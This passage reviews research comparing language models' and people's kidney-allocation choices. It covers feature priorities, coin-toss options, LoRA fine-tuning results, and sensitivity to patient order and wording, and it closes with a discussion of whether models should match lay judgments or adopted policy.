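People ranked the healthy young heavy drinker above the healthy old light drinker. Five of the nine models reversed this order. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to ranking patients strictly by drinking first, and both DeepSeek models came close to ranking them strictly by age first. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro ranked all eight patients as people did. Hosseini's summary in the Penn State statement, that chatbots "fixate on a single factor, like drinking habits", fits some of the models much better than others.

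The priorities also depended on whether the models were given a record of earlier questions and answers. Without it, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to putting age strictly first. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose whichever patient was called "Patient A" whenever a young heavy drinker was paired with an old light drinker of equal health. A user who asks a chatbot about one pair of patients provides no such record, so the ranking in the table may not predict the answer she gets.

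### Does a model that leans on one feature use a heuristic?

A heuristic ignores some of the available information, and the win rates cannot show that a model does this. Suppose a model gives 4 points for light drinking, 2 for youth and 1 for having no other illness. Youth and health together add up to only 3 points, so they can never outweigh light drinking. The model therefore makes the same 28 choices as one that follows the strict order, even though it counts every feature in every comparison.

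One of the 14 pairs from the first test sets a 90-year-old who doesn't drink against a 32-year-old who had two drinks a day. A strict drinking-first rule would give the kidney to the 90-year-old, but Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the 32-year-old every time. An age gap of 58 years outweighed two drinks a day, while a gap of 40 years did not outweigh the difference between five drinks a day and one a month. This rules out the strict rule but not every heuristic, because the choices fit both a weighted sum and a feature order that skips small gaps in drinking and returns to them only to break ties.

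A better test would change a feature the model seems to ignore and look for any effect on its answer. Researchers can do this more precisely with an open model such as Llama than with a person, because they can read the probability the model gives to each answer. Suppose the model gives the light drinker 99% when both patients are otherwise healthy and 97% when the light drinker has cancer. The choice is the same, but the odds have fallen from 99:1 to about 32:1, so the illness affected the judgment. If the model considered features in a strict order, the odds would not change. Researchers would have to repeat the test with the patients in both positions, because the label "Patient A" can matter a lot.

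Even if a language model appeared to consider patients' features in a strict order, it would do so for a different reason than a person. People ignore some facts partly to save effort. A model processes every word of the question whether or not a fact affects its answer, so ignoring the waiting list saves it no computation.

### Contested cases and coin tosses

The models agreed with people on the pairs of patients from Boerstler and colleagues in which one patient was better on every feature. On the pairs that divided people, most models often preferred the patient whom fewer people chose. They gave more weight than people did to life-years and work hours, and less to waiting time and obesity.

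The researchers then added "flip a coin" as an option for the 14 pairs. People had chosen the coin flip in 30% of their answers, but the models almost never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, but still far less often than people. Replacing the coin flip with "both patients deserve the kidney", "neither patient deserves the kidney", "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

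The models also varied less than people when they had to choose. About 17% of human answers went against the majority, while the models departed from their own usual answer between 0.2% (Llama 3.3) and 6.2% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of the time. These figures measure different things, because the human one includes disagreement between people, while each model is a single respondent asked repeatedly. Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a hospital would probably query one model over and over. That is a good reason to worry about a model standing in for the public, but it doesn't show how a model compares with one person, who departs from her own usual choice in roughly 6% to 20% of answers on difficult pairs.

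### Fine-tuning on people's choices

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of the answers someone wants. A model stores what it has learned in large grids of numbers, and adjusting all of them takes a lot of computing. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves each original grid W alone and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two thin grids:

new grid = W + BA

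If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. The researchers used a rank of 32, so B would have 32 columns and A would have 32 rows. Together they would contain 2 × 4,096 × 32 numbers, or about 262,000, which is about 1.6% as many as W.

The researchers fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 choices, 30 from each of 132 people in McElfresh and colleagues' data, and tested them on each person's remaining ten choices. The table shows the percentage of choices the models predicted correctly.

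| Model | Two options: before | After | Coin allowed: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54 | 69 | 41 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 | 74 | 46 | 59 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58 | 77 | 45 | 66 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56 | 72 | 41 | 56 |
| Decision tree, same data | – | 78 | – | 64 |

Before fine-tuning, the models did little better than guessing. They favoured the lighter drinker less often than people did, so giving drinking too much weight is not a general trait of language models. Fine-tuning corrected this, but a simple decision tree learned about as much from the same answers.

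Nearly 4,000 choices is a small dataset for a language model, though not for a survey. Using far fewer did not work with larger models. When the researchers put 20 of one person's choices into the prompt and asked the models to predict her next 20, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 58% to 64% and GPT-4o fell from 61% to 57%. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices reached 82%. The scores also measure agreement with people rather than consistency, so a model could score well and still change its answer when the patients' positions are swapped.

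None of the four models tossed a coin before fine-tuning. Afterwards they did so fairly often, but more than 60% of their tosses fell where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the person's own tosses. By comparison, if people tossed a coin in 30% of cases and a model did so in a random 30%, then 70% of the model's tosses would fall where the person chose, and it would miss 70% of the person's tosses. The fine-tuned models seem to have learned that people sometimes toss a coin, but little about when. Part of the problem is that the prompts did not identify the respondent, so a model could not tell a decisive person from a hesitant one. Khanna (2026), in *Ethical Decision-making with AI*, likewise concludes that fine-tuning improves agreement overall but misses nuances in people's preferences.

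### Newer models and past conduct

Three of the same researchers have since found almost the opposite behaviour. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-v4-Pro and Llama 4 Scout. They ran seven of them both with and without "thinking", a mode in which the model writes out reasoning before it answers, making 19 configurations. The models could choose either of two patients or decide at random. One patient had no harmful habits, and the other had drunk heavily, used drugs or smoked, but had since stopped.

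In an earlier study by Chan and colleagues, people gave the kidney to the patient without the habit in 67.6% of cases, gave it to the patient with the habit in 3.2%, and left the rest to chance. Most model configurations left the choice to chance nearly every time. Models with thinking chose the patient without the habit in only 9.4% of answers, and models without thinking did so in 24.7%. Llama 4 Scout was an exception and almost always chose that patient. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to people overall, but gave the kidney to the patient with the habit about 20% of the time.

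In a related set of cases, the models held patients about as responsible for the habit as people did, with average ratings of 4.43 out of 5 for models and 4.42 for people. But the models rated allocation based on the habit as unfair, at 5.6 on a 7-point scale, compared with an average of 3.9 for people. The patient's knowledge of the risk also affected the models' choices more. Models without thinking chose the other patient 37.4% of the time if the drinker, smoker or drug user had known the risk, and 12.6% if they had neither known nor had easy access to the information, while people's answers barely changed.

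These models readily chose chance, although the older ones had avoided the coin flip. Hosseini and colleagues got the same result when they reworded the option as "flip a coin" or "leave it to chance". They attribute the difference to the scenario, in which the patients are otherwise identical and the habit makes no medical difference. This is plausible because the older pairs gave no such assurance, so the lighter drinker could have looked like the better medical prospect. But the models also differed between the studies. Testing the newer models on the original 14 pairs would help separate the two explanations.

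Language models have also favored equal treatment elsewhere in medicine. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) reports that 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, put equal distribution of resources ahead of benefit to the patient.

### Order, wording and stated reasons

Dickerson and colleagues tested how much the order of the patients and questions affected the models' choices in the 14 pairs. Describing Patient B first changed the preferred patient in five pairs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one for GPT-4o and none for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Changing the order of the questions changed the preferred patient in six pairs for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Almost all the changes involved dependents, the feature on which the models' choices differed most.

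They also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. At both the lowest and the highest setting, most models' answers appeared to reverse on the same two pairs of patients, one differing by a drink and the other by a dependent. Swapping the two pairs in the records would make the answers match almost perfectly across settings, so a labelling slip seems more likely than a real effect.

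Research on other moral questions has found similar problems. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reviews audits showing that changes in order, wording or labels can alter models' answers. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) presents each pair in both orders to reduce order bias. *OMIT the Action* (2026) cites a finding by Cheung and colleagues that models, even more than people, judge harmful acts as worse than equally harmful omissions. A model might therefore answer differently when asked which patient to pass over than when asked which to choose, though nobody seems to have tested this with kidneys.

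A model that ranks many patients through pairwise comparisons can be inconsistent in two ways. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measured both for Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models on emergency patients and homeless households. One measure counts circles within a single run:

ζ = 1 − (number of circular triples) / (largest possible number)

Five patients can produce at most five circular triples, so one circular triple gives a ζ of 0.8. The other measure, Kendall's τ, compares the rankings from two runs. It is the share of pairs the two runs order alike minus the share they order differently. Five patients make ten pairs, so disagreement on one pair gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Llama always had the fewest circular triples, but Qwen's rankings were the most stable from run to run, so a hospital that checked only one measure could pick the wrong model. Neither measure can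 detect a model's bias if it is perfectly consistent.

The reasons models give are also uncertain evidence of how they decide. Hosseini and colleagues read the written reasoning of models that rated a patient highly responsible but still chose at random. Most of it mentioned the patient's responsibility but gave priority to fairness or equal treatment. This is consistent with the models' ratings, but such text may not describe what produced the answer, just as P17's explanation did not in the kidney interviews. Researchers could test this by deleting the passage about fairness and seeing whether the model still chooses at random.

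### Thought and stakes

Wu and colleagues also gave their story about the doctor and the line of patients to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral 8x7B, all much older models. When the illnesses were more serious, GPT-4's ratings moved in the same direction as people's. Its rating for treating the first in line fell from 7.0 to 6.5, and its rating for treating someone else rose from 3.4 to 4.8. But when asked whom the doctor should treat first, GPT-4 always followed the order of the line. Mixtral favoured breaking the order however serious the illnesses were, and GPT-3.5 often gave no rating.

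GPT-4's ratings are a further reason to doubt that the change in people's ratings shows extra thought. The researchers asked it for a single number, and its ratings changed even though a model of that kind does about the same amount of computation for each number it produces, however serious the case. Researchers could test this more directly with models that reason in writing, by comparing how much they write about mild and serious cases. More reasoning would not necessarily bring the models' judgments closer to people's. In Hosseini and colleagues' study, thinking raised the responsibility ratings of five of the seven models towards the human level, but did not make their allocations more like people's.

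### Whether models should match lay judgments

A model that advises on kidney allocation will prioritise some patient features over others, and comparing its choices with people's is one way to find out which. Without that comparison, a committee might not notice that its chatbot prioritises drinking over age. Dickerson and colleagues also worry that a confident answer hides reasonable disagreement. They recommend showing several defensible choices with their frequencies, and stating whose values the system represents. If people split 60 to 40 over two patients, a model that always picks the more popular one leaves out the view of the other 40%.

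But the participants were mostly from Western populations, had no specified medical training, and judged invented patients. Their majority view can also conflict with policy. Two-thirds of people preferred the patient without a harmful habit, whereas US rules forbid ranking listed patients by whether substance use caused their disease. A model fine-tuned to match those answers would learn to break the rule. Hosseini and colleagues say they want to describe the gap between models and people, not to endorse either side. (The dispute over copying people's rules applies here too.)

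A model that predicts public opinion should reproduce the spread of people's answers, including their coin tosses, but a system that allocates organs should follow the adopted policy even when it disagrees with a survey. An ordinary program that calculates the policy's score is a better choice for allocation than any of these models, because it gives the same answer whichever patient is listed first.
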